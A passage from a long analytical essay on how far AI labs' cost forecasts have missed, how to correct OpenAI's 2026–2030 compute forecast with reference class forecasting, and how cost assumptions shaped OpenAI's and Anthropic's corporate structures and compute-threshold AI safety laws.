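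Optimism explains the money forecasts much less well. Optimists would be expected to overestimate revenue, but OpenAI's revenue forecasts have been close, and Anthropic's forecast for 2026 was far too low. Anthropic's error might not count against the theory, since Amodei says the company deliberately plans for a slow-growth case. But OpenAI's founders also overestimated near-term spending and staff. Their plan for 900 employees is hard to call pessimistic, because Brockman wanted the lab to grow. He was optimistic about how much money it would raise, which made the cost forecast too high.

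Optimistic planners underestimate costs when they expect the work to be easy, and overestimate how much they will be able to spend when they expect investors to be generous. At OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, the shortage of money had the greater effect on spending. After Microsoft and other investors removed that shortage, the difficulty of the work and the company's ambitions could push costs up much more.

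It is hard to tell optimism from persuasion in OpenAI's cash-burn forecasts since 2025, because either would make the forecast losses too small and the forecast profits too early. Telling them apart would require the forecasts that OpenAI's finance staff made for their own use, and only a few leaked totals from those are public.

### A choice to grow

A company's spending is partly its own decision. OpenAI's defenders can therefore argue that it chose to spend more than it had forecast because it saw a bigger opportunity, not because it had misjudged what anything would cost.

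There is good evidence that the labs exceeded their forecasts partly because they chose to do more than they had planned. The lab that OpenAI's founders described in 2015 cost about what Altman and Brockman had privately planned for it. OpenAI's marketing bill, a discretionary expense, rose fivefold in 2025. The company has also cut spending when it wanted to: 财联社 reports that it shelved several expensive side projects, including its video model, Sora, after Altman told staff to concentrate on the chatbot. Anthropic, too, may have built the model described in its 2023 pitch deck for roughly the $1 billion it had forecast, and then built many more.

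We can test the argument by splitting the error ratio into a part for scale and a part for cost at a given scale:

r = (actual scale ÷ planned scale) × (actual cost per unit ÷ planned cost per unit)

In autumn 2025, OpenAI expected to spend $47 billion in cash in 2026 on revenue of $30 billion. By December 2026, those figures were $80 billion and $35 billion. With revenue as the measure of scale,

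1.70 ≈ 1.17 × 1.46

Sales growth raised spending by a factor of 1.17, and higher spending per dollar of sales raised it by a further factor of 1.46, which looks like an ordinary overrun.

The answer changes if OpenAI spent the money in 2026 to serve customers in 2027. Its revenue forecast for 2027 has risen by a factor of 1.75, from $60 billion to $105 billion. On that measure, the increase in scale explains the whole overrun, and cost per unit has fallen by about 3%. The defense therefore depends on revenue that OpenAI has not yet earned. If 2027 revenue is $60 billion after all, the company will have spent for growth that didn't come, and the forecast will be no more accurate even if the spending was deliberate.

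The labs' own choices are a weaker defense for claims about what a goal requires, such as Sutskever's claim that AGI would take $10 billion. OpenAI has spent more than that on research alone, which its decision to add products and customers doesn't fully explain.

A lab also has less freedom to choose once it has signed its contracts. Anthropic chose to reserve hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity, but it must pay for about 70% of what Tully counted whether or not customers arrive. It is also not hard to predict that a lab will choose to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic both went far beyond their first plans once investors offered them the money, and competition gave them strong reasons to accept it. A forecaster estimating a new lab's costs should expect it to do the same if it succeeds.

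## How to correct a current cost forecast

Anyone using a lab's forecast today can correct it by finding out how far off similar forecasts were and adjusting for that error, even without knowing exactly why those forecasts missed. OpenAI's July 2026 projection of about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030 is a good example because most of the money is still unspent.

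### The outside view

The method comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. A builder finishes on time only if no supplier is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather stays good. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high. Kahneman and Tversky called these underestimates the planning fallacy, and noted that people often commit it even when they are penalized for guessing too low.

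Kahneman once worked with a team that expected to write a school curriculum in Israel in 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight more years, as Flyvbjerg relates in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006).

Kahneman and Tversky proposed pulling an estimate toward the average of its class:

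corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the predictions were useless and 1 if they were perfect. If an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, similar novels average 4,000 and ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. For development projects, they suggested comparing percentage overruns, since dollar costs differ too much between technologies. They also reported that people set their ranges far too narrow. When people gave a range they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside it more than a quarter of the time.

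Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their overruns were distributed and places the new project in that distribution. The UK's transport department adopted the method in 2004. Its planners add 15% to a road budget for a 50% chance of staying within it, or 32% for an 80% chance. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh had estimated £255 million and added 25%, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants using the rail figures got £357 million for a 50% chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure* (Park, 2021) found that British cost estimates improved notably under the method.

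### Overruns by project type

Flyvbjerg's database has grown from 258 transport projects to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. The mean overrun is 62%, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, but overruns vary enormously by project type. The table combines his 2006 transport figures with figures from his 2023 book, which Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes at length. The reactor figures come from the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, and the information technology (IT) figures come from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022).

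| Project type | Mean overrun | Median overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | – |
| Boiling water reactors | 179% | 119% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | – |
| Pressurized water reactors | 95% | 47% |
| IT projects | 80% | 0% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% |
| Roads | 20% | 15% |
| Solar power | 1% | – |

Flyvbjerg generally measures overruns from the final decision to go ahead. In the 2023 book he adds that they would be much higher, sometimes several times higher, if he included inflation and measured from early business cases.

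The median IT project came in on budget, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the budget because a few projects went far over. The worst was a small piece of software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The mean also depends heavily on the sample. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of only 27% in 1,471 projects, although one project in six overran by 200% on average. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 project types and found that the extreme overruns in IT are so large that the average does not stabilize as the sample grows. According to Percival's summary of that study, only 41% of IT projects went over budget, but 18% went over by more than half, and those overran by 453% on average.

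### Dams, computer systems or open-ended research

An AI data center, like a solar farm, consists of the same equipment installed many times over. Flyvbjerg argues that repetition lets crews learn and work faster, so the cost of each new gigawatt should be fairly predictable. The number of gigawatts is much less predictable. OpenAI revises the size of its plans several times a year, whereas engineers settle the size of a dam before construction starts.

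In this respect a lab is more like a research program whose goal changes, as Cyc's did. IT is probably the closest of Flyvbjerg's project types. Unclear goals may explain the extreme overruns of IT projects, though the 2026 study could neither prove nor rule this out.

Construction records are a good guide to the price of a given amount of compute, but the labs' own records are a better guide to how much compute they will decide to buy. A lab's total spending depends on both price and quantity, so the labs' past spending forecasts are the best reference class to start the correction from.

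### The procedure

1. Restate the forecast in one unit and over one period.
2. Decide whether it concerns the cost of staying at the frontier or of reaching a fixed capability.
3. Choose past forecasts of the same kind, made about as far ahead.
4. Take the base-10 logarithm of each error ratio (actual divided by forecast).
5. Shift the forecast by the mean of these logarithms and widen it by their spread.
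6. Adjust for any incentive that was weaker or stronger in the past cases.
7. Check the result against physical and financial limits.

With F as the forecast, m as the mean of the past log errors and s as their standard deviation, step 5 is

corrected median = F × 10^m

80% range = F × 10^(m ± 1.28s)

The 1.28 is there because 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its middle.

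For the compute bill, F is $856 billion in current dollars, including OpenAI's own data centers. This spending is spread over five years, so it has no single horizon. If it starts at the $50 billion OpenAI expected for 2026 and grows by a fixed factor each year, that factor is about 1.65 and the bill for 2030 alone is $366 billion. If each year's spending is dated to the end of that year, the average dollar is spent 3.4 years after the forecast. OpenAI probably expects a flatter path, because it forecasts revenue of only $350 billion for 2030.

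The forecast is for costs at the frontier, since OpenAI plans to keep building better models and serving more users. A forecast of the cost of a fixed capability would need a different correction, because that cost falls every year.

### How the answer depends on the cases

The table corrects the $856 billion with four different sets of past forecasts. Dollar figures are in trillions.

| Past forecasts used | Cases | m | s | Corrected median | 80% range |
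|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total cash spending in 2025 and 2026 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.77 to 1.52 |
| AI spending, several forecasters | 5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.84 |
| The same, plus Brockman's ceiling for 2018 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.43 to 2.30 |
| OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 and 2026 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 0.65 to 4.21 |

The second set consists of Sutskever's twelve-month hardware budget (with an error ratio of 1.1), the eighth year of his implied path to AGI (1.8), Cotra's estimate of the cost of the largest training run of 2025 (1.1), Anthropic's 2023 budget for one model (2.0) and OpenAI's autumn 2025 forecast of its 2026 spending (1.7). This set is the best of the four because its forecasts come from different people and look 3.4 years ahead on average, the same as the compute bill. The match is still rough because, for example, Anthropic's ratio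 includes spending that its forecast was not meant to cover.

Adding one case, Brockman's private ceiling of $150 million for 2018, lowers the median by more than a fifth and halves the bottom of the range. It is reasonable to leave it out because he meant it as a maximum, but someone who wanted a lower answer could easily argue for including it.

The cash-burn set gives the highest answer and is the wrong choice, because burn magnifies errors in spending.

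Flyvbjerg's project classes give an equally wide range of corrected forecasts. Using the median IT project would leave the forecast at $856 billion, and using the median rail project would raise it to $1.2 trillion. Using nuclear plants would raise it to $1.26 trillion for pressurized water reactors and $1.87 trillion for boiling water reactors.

### Why the true range is wider

The 1.28 in the formula is only right when there are many past cases. With n cases, a better multiplier is

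t × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from a standard statistical table and grows as n shrinks. For four independent cases the multiplier is about 1.83. Applied to OpenAI's cash spending, it widens the range to between $0.67 trillion and $1.76 trillion.

However, those four cases are not independent, because two are forecasts of the 2025 outcome and two are forecasts of the 2026 outcome. If we average the errors within each year and treat the results as two cases, the multiplier rises to 3.8 and the range becomes $0.33 trillion to $3.5 trillion. We can therefore infer very little about 2030 from OpenAI's recent record alone.

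The missing cases probably bias the correction upward by making overruns in labs' total spending look too large. Labs that ran out of money leave few records, and many of them must have spent less than they planned because they stopped spending when they closed. Flyvbjerg's IT data has a similar gap because it leaves out terminated projects, but for projects with a fixed goal, this makes overruns look too small.

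The bell curve is another weak point. In their 2022 study of IT projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the logarithms of large overruns don't follow one. A power law, which allows far more extreme cases, fitted better. Their fitted curve implies that about one in eight of the projects that cost more than twice their budget cost more than ten times their budget. OpenAI can't overrun tenfold, because nobody could supply $8.6 trillion, but a fat tail makes costs near the top of the range more likely than the formula suggests.

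Correcting mechanically for horizon creates the opposite problem. OpenAI's four cash-spending forecasts were made only 0.8 years ahead on average. If we divide their errors by their horizons and assume the same error for every year until the average dollar of the compute bill is spent, the median rises to $2.2 trillion. To reach that total, OpenAI's spending would have to grow about 2.2-fold every year and hit $1.3 trillion in 2030. Growth may have to slow, so errors from a period of very fast growth are a poor guide to future ones.

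### Incentives behind the July figure

A correction based on past errors already accounts for the usual optimism and salesmanship, so adjusting for them again would count them twice. A further adjustment is justified only if the current forecaster's incentives differ from those of past forecasters.

Stan reports that OpenAI prepared the July forecast for a computing deal, and a company negotiating for capacity has a reason to look like a big customer. *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion* (Mathew, 2026) describes the target OpenAI gave investors in February as a retreat to more grounded planning when a huge funding round was near. The July forecast therefore probably understates costs less than one written for investors would.

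The best measure of this incentive is the 11% gap in February between OpenAI's internal forecast and its public target. Dividing the $1.28 trillion median by 1.11, an adjustment based mostly on judgment, lowers it to about $1.15 trillion.

Flyvbjerg thinks the method works best when forecasters want to be right. Forecasters who profit from a misleading number have no reason to adopt the method, so he proposes independent reviews and penalties. An outsider can still apply the correction without the lab's cooperation.

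### Limits on growth

OpenAI's forecast bill of $366 billion for 2030 comes to about $12 billion per gigawatt if the company meets its target of 30 gigawatts by then. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning a gigawatt of capacity at $7 billion to $13 billion, so the forecast is at least consistent with OpenAI's power plans. At the same cost per gigawatt, OpenAI would need about 51 gigawatts in 2030 to spend a five-year total of $1.28 trillion, and more than 100 to spend $2.2 trillion.

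Even the 36 gigawatts that OpenAI wanted in late 2025 would match the power needs of a state somewhat larger than Florida, Fortune reported. Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data center operating in September 2026 had 0.95 gigawatts. OpenAI would need more than thirty data centers of that size to meet its current target, and over a hundred to reach the mechanically corrected figure.

Sites are also getting harder to find. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten US states that November. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Developers can build elsewhere, but delays would push some spending past 2030, and scarcer sites could cost more.

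Chip supply is a looser limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and operations per dollar improve about 1.38-fold a year, so spending on chips is growing roughly 1.8-fold a year. OpenAI's forecast requires growth of 1.65-fold a year, and the $1.28 trillion median requires 1.88-fold. To reach the median, OpenAI would have to take a slightly larger share of the market each year.

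Money is probably the tightest limit. OpenAI's July forecast implies that it will burn roughly $250 billion of cash after September 2026 and before the end of 2030, and it has a little over $100 billion in the bank. Even if the forecast were exactly right, OpenAI would have to raise about $150 billion. If compute cost $1.28 trillion and brought in no extra revenue, the gap would grow to about $570 billion, nearly half of OpenAI's valuation in its current fundraising round. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) puts that valuation at $1.25 trillion and reports that faster spending has made the round harder.

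Not all of investors' doubts imply lower costs for OpenAI. In early December, The Information ran a headline about unsold servers and falling chip rental rates. Lower rates would cut the cost of capacity that OpenAI hasn't yet contracted for. But if rates are falling because customers want less AI, OpenAI will also have less revenue to pay for the capacity it has already ordered.

### What faster research does to the bill

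Good evidence also suggests that each dollar of compute is buying more progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) calculated that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. AI may also improve how labs choose experiments, which use most of their research compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best of 24 human experts on eight research tasks.

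The past pattern suggests that OpenAI will need more compute than it expects. With an elasticity of demand of 1.6, halving the price of effective compute raises total spending by about half. That pattern held while investors were willing to pay, and it could easily end if they stop.

How much AI is speeding up research as a whole also remains disputed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's head, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

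### A working range for OpenAI's bill

A sensible working median for the compute bill is about $1.1 trillion, 30% above OpenAI's figure, with an 80% range of $0.6 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The top of the range comes from the mixed set of forecasters. The bottom is lower than that set implies, to allow for a funding shortage like the one that held OpenAI below its plans between 2018 and 2020. Neither end is precise, and a reader who gives more weight to the financial limits could reasonably choose a median close to OpenAI's figure.

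The 2027 compute bill will be the first real test of the forecast. If spending grows smoothly from $50 billion in 2026, the bill will be about $82 billion on the path to $856 billion and about $90 billion on the path to $1.1 trillion. OpenAI's December forecasts, which imply total cash costs of $145 billion in 2027, already point to the higher path. Compute makes up about 63% of expected cash costs in 2026 and 77% of those in the July five-year plan. Applying those shares to 2027 gives a compute bill of $91 billion to $111 billion. But that budget assumes revenue will triple, and OpenAI may not be able to afford it otherwise.

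## Rules and institutions that rest on cost forecasts

OpenAI revises its compute forecasts several times a year. Founders and legislators write their beliefs about cost into charters and laws, which take much longer to change. OpenAI's first charter suited a lab that could fund itself through donations, and several AI safety laws cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute.

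### OpenAI's changes of legal form

On November 20, 2015, before OpenAI opened, Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better than a nonprofit alone, according to emails that OpenAI later published. The founders chose a nonprofit anyway, but changed their minds as they came to expect higher computing costs. On July 13, 2017, a day after Sutskever's email about hardware, Brockman wrote that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought a nonprofit might no longer be right. Eight days later he proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project.

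OpenAI's founders couldn't agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. In September 2017 he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Sutskever and Brockman told him they feared he would end up with absolute control over AGI, and the talks collapsed the same day. By January 2018 the founders had also given up on selling a new cryptocurrency, which Musk opposed. He then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the staff didn't want to work there.

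In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The value of that promise depended on how much capital OpenAI would need. If a lab raises sums K₁, K₂ and so on, with caps of c₁, c₂ and so on, investors can take up to

c₁K₁ + c₂K₂ + …

before the nonprofit is sure of receiving anything. Suppose that a lab raises its first $1 billion at a cap of 100 and all later money at a cap of 20. If it needs $10 billion altogether, which was Sutskever's ceiling for the hardware to build AGI, investors can take the first $280 billion. If it needs $100 billion, they can take the first $2.1 trillion. An underestimate of cost could therefore leave the nonprofit with far less than its founders intended, even if nobody touched the caps.

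OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it reorganized the company as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

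New fundraising dilutes the foundation's stake without weakening its power over the board. Its stake fell from 26% to about 22% if the $852 billion valuation of May 2026 included the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised and the foundation bought none of the new shares.

The trial in Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether these changes were lawful. Semafor reports that Musk claimed Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes". After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the limit was three years and that the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had violated its original purpose. The jury was only advisory, but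 OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

### Necessity or convenience

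OpenAI's leaders say the cost of compute forced them to change the organization's structure. In October 2022, someone at OpenAI drafted a reply to Musk saying they had seen "no alternative to a structure change given the amount of capital we needed".

The founders' own forecasts support this for 2019. Sutskever wanted $12 million of hardware in the first year, and even the slower path to his $10 billion total implied that spending would grow about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, hardware alone would have cost about $69 million in the third year and $166 million in the fourth. The nonprofit never received more than $50 million in a year. The founders could therefore see that donations would run out, even without foreseeing today's costs.

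A need for outside capital doesn't determine who should control the company or how much investors should earn. In January 2018 Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments, but in the same email he wrote that OpenAI must try its best to stay a nonprofit. Four months earlier, he and Sutskever had admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. People who stood to own shares had a personal reason to accept the argument that OpenAI needed investors to cover its costs.

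Musk's account is weak evidence for the theory that money was only a pretext. According to OPB, he accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. Yet he had registered a for-profit company himself, and OpenAI sent him the March 2019 announcement in advance. OpenAI says he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

The argument from necessity is weaker for 2025. By then OpenAI had raised tens of billions of dollars under the capped structure, so the caps didn't make fundraising impossible. They did make it harder, since SoftBank had reserved the right to invest billions less if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI might have raised enough with the caps by selling a larger share of the company or growing more slowly, but no one can check that now.

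### Anthropic's trust and founder shares

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's structure come under strain, and they separated control from money more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Power | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters and on the other directors | None |
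| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters | None |
| A | Public shareholders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to bring expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation.

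Fundraising can't dilute the trust's power or the founders' 50.1%, because neither depends on how many shares other people own. In an ordinary company, founders who began with 60% of the votes and sold a fifth of the company in each of three rounds would be left with about 31% (60% × 0.8³). Anthropic's founders would still have 50.1% after any number of rounds. For the structure to work, they therefore didn't have to forecast correctly whether Anthropic would need $5 billion or $500 billion.

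The drawback of this protection is that public shareholders can't replace the management for spending their money badly, and outsiders can't easily remove trustees who neglect their job. Investors have accepted these terms so far, putting $91.6 billion into Anthropic's share sale.

The trust's voting rights also don't release Anthropic from its compute contracts. If the trust's directors decided to slow down, the company would still owe about $70.7 billion under those contracts for the 12 months after September 2026. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Six weeks of payments at that rate come to about $8 billion, but Anthropic can use the chips for other research and for customers in the meantime. A long halt to all sales would be a much harder test of the trust's independence.

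Formal control of an AI lab can mean little in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal right to fire Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's trust could face the same threat, whatever powers its shares give it.

### Laws with a compute or cost threshold

Legislators have mostly used compute as the trigger for AI safety rules, sometimes together with cost or revenue:

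| Rule | Main trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
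| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents, but can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

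The 10^25 FLOP line was a reasonable marker of the frontier in 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models near it. A training run of that size costs about $22 million at the prices behind Denain and Wu's central estimate. If hardware keeps improving 1.38-fold a year, it will cost about $6 million in four years, and many ordinary software companies will be able to afford one. If prices fall more slowly, the rule will apply only to large developers for longer.

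President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. GPT-4 fell well short of 10^26, so the general threshold would matter only once companies spent much more on training. Spending soon rose that far, but President Trump revoked the order before xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations. If spending had stalled, the general threshold would have covered no models, even as better algorithms made models below it more capable. The lower threshold for biology at least allowed for the danger that a cheap, specialized model could pose.

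California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a $100 million cost threshold, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. Estimates of GPT-4's cost differ 20-fold depending on the accounting method, so specifying which prices to use avoided ambiguity. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

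The dollar test would soon have determined which models the law covered. If a 10^26 run costs $225 million, cheaper hardware brings it below $100 million after about two and a half years, and a developer could then exceed 10^26 without being covered. This protects small companies as compute gets cheaper, but it also exempts increasingly capable models. With both cheaper hardware and better algorithms, $100 million buys about 70 times as much effective compute after three years. If compute had instead become more expensive, the dollar test would have excluded nobody and the law would have worked like a plain compute threshold.

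In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. That law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a badly chosen threshold does less harm.

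California's SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates', must publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed a bill with a $100 million compute-cost test, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to closely match California's law, including the revenue test.

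A revenue test works if every lab that can build a dangerous model also has a large business. OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Safe Superintelligence, which plans no product before superintelligence, could spend all the money it has raised on research and never meet the test. The test will miss few labs if frontier AI stays expensive, because most will need revenue from customers to fund it, but more labs could reach the frontier without large sales if it becomes cheap.

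The 10^26 FLOP threshold may already be too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even with no limits on its research. Under California's law, a company that stayed below the threshold would not count as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Anthropic probably still counts because of its largest models.

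Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. When its draft of a federal law leaked in October, David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He is right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies as hardware prices fall. A revenue test would exempt most startups, but it would also exempt a well-funded lab with no product.

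The draft would also make mistakes harder to correct. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, without letting the US Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Only Congress could then tighten the rules. The rival FRONTIER Act would override the same state laws but sets standards for evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

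### A fixed threshold under two kinds of error

Suppose a legislature wants to oversee every model that could help a novice attack a power grid, and that training such a model takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The legislature sets its threshold at that amount and doesn't change it.

If algorithms then improve threefold a year and hardware 1.38-fold, the same capability quickly becomes cheap:

| Year | FLOP needed | Cost of the run |
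|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | $225 million |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $54 million |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $13 million |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.2 million |

By 2027 a developer can build the dangerous model with a third of the compute that triggers the law. By 2029 the model also takes less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and thousands of companies can afford the final training run. The threefold yearly rate may be too low, since MIRI found improvements of 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with a known capability. At 16-fold, the model would fall below the EU's threshold within a year.

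Now suppose the legislature was wrong in the other direction. The capability takes 10^28 FLOP, and algorithms stop improving. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a frontier of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take almost three years to reach 10^28. Until then, no model the law covers would have the dangerous capability. The price of a 10^26 run would also fall to about $86 million over three years, so more companies would have to comply each year. They would have a good case for repealing the law, even when models were about to reach the dangerous level.

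Lowering the threshold would fix the problem in the first case and make it worse in the second. A legislature that can't predict what a capability will cost therefore can't rely on a very low fixed threshold for safety, because it would cover an enormous number of harmless models.

### How many companies can afford advanced AI

A threshold set high enough to cover only a few companies rests on the belief that cost will prevent others from building advanced AI. This is still largely true of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, which few organizations could pay for long.

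This is much less true of models about half a year behind the most advanced ones. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Epoch AI estimated in October that these open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one of the fields these laws address.

Unreleased models at the largest labs make the true gap longer. 机器之心 reports that in August Anthropic already had an internal model that predicted text almost as well as Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in early December. But even a one-year gap would be short compared with the time it can take to pass a law and put it into force.

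We can roughly estimate how long cost alone would keep out a developer with a small budget. If a final run costs C today and a developer can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor q each year, the wait is

t = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(q)

A follower with a $10 million budget would have to wait about 2.2 years to afford the equivalent of a $225 million run at q = 4.1, the rate in the example above. With MIRI's estimates of catch-up progress and the same hardware trend, the wait is between about eight months and a year. These estimates leave out experiments and staff, which the follower would also have to pay for, though copying might reduce that cost.

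Someone who only wants to use a model doesn't have to wait or train anything. Once a developer publishes the weights, obtaining them costs almost nothing, and the user pays only for computers to run the model. A law that covers a handful of developers can still influence what they release, but it gives regulators no control over copies already in circulation.

High costs limit who can build the best model in a given month, but they are a poor reason to expect that only a few companies will ever have a given capability. Laws meant for dangerous capabilities have mostly relied on that expectation.

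### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators should use them to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to measure danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and argue that regulators should rely on other evidence to decide what safeguards a model needs. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but cannot yet test the model's capabilities. Outsiders can check the compute figure against chips and electricity. A threshold also spares thousands of small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless.

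This is a good defense of having a threshold, but how well it supports a particular law depends on how that law treats the models its threshold misclassifies. Covering a harmless model does little damage if the developer can quickly show that it is harmless, but a dangerous model below the threshold is a serious problem unless regulators have another way to regulate it.

The EU law allows both mistakes to be corrected. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models, though it has to notice them and devote staff time to them. California's law lets officials recommend changes to its definitions each year from 2027, but they can't add a particular model. A model below 10^26 operations therefore stays outside California's frontier rules until legislators act, which gives the threshold more weight than a first filter should have.

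### Rules that survive a wrong forecast

Legislators could revise a compute threshold every year, but they would first have to decide whether it should follow a fixed level of capability or the frontier. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 10^26 threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years to keep covering the same capability. To keep covering only the frontier, it would have to rise to about 1.25 × 10^28 over the same period if training compute keeps growing at its recent rate. These figures differ more than 3,000-fold, so a legislature that asks an agency to keep the number "up to date" without saying which it means has left the main decision open.

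A law that fixed the yearly change in advance would again depend on a forecast. If the schedule assumes threefold progress a year and the true rate is sixfold, the threshold is eight times too high after three years. An agency could avoid this by setting the threshold from recent measurements, but it would need technical staff, and companies would have to plan training runs without knowing which rules will apply when they finish.

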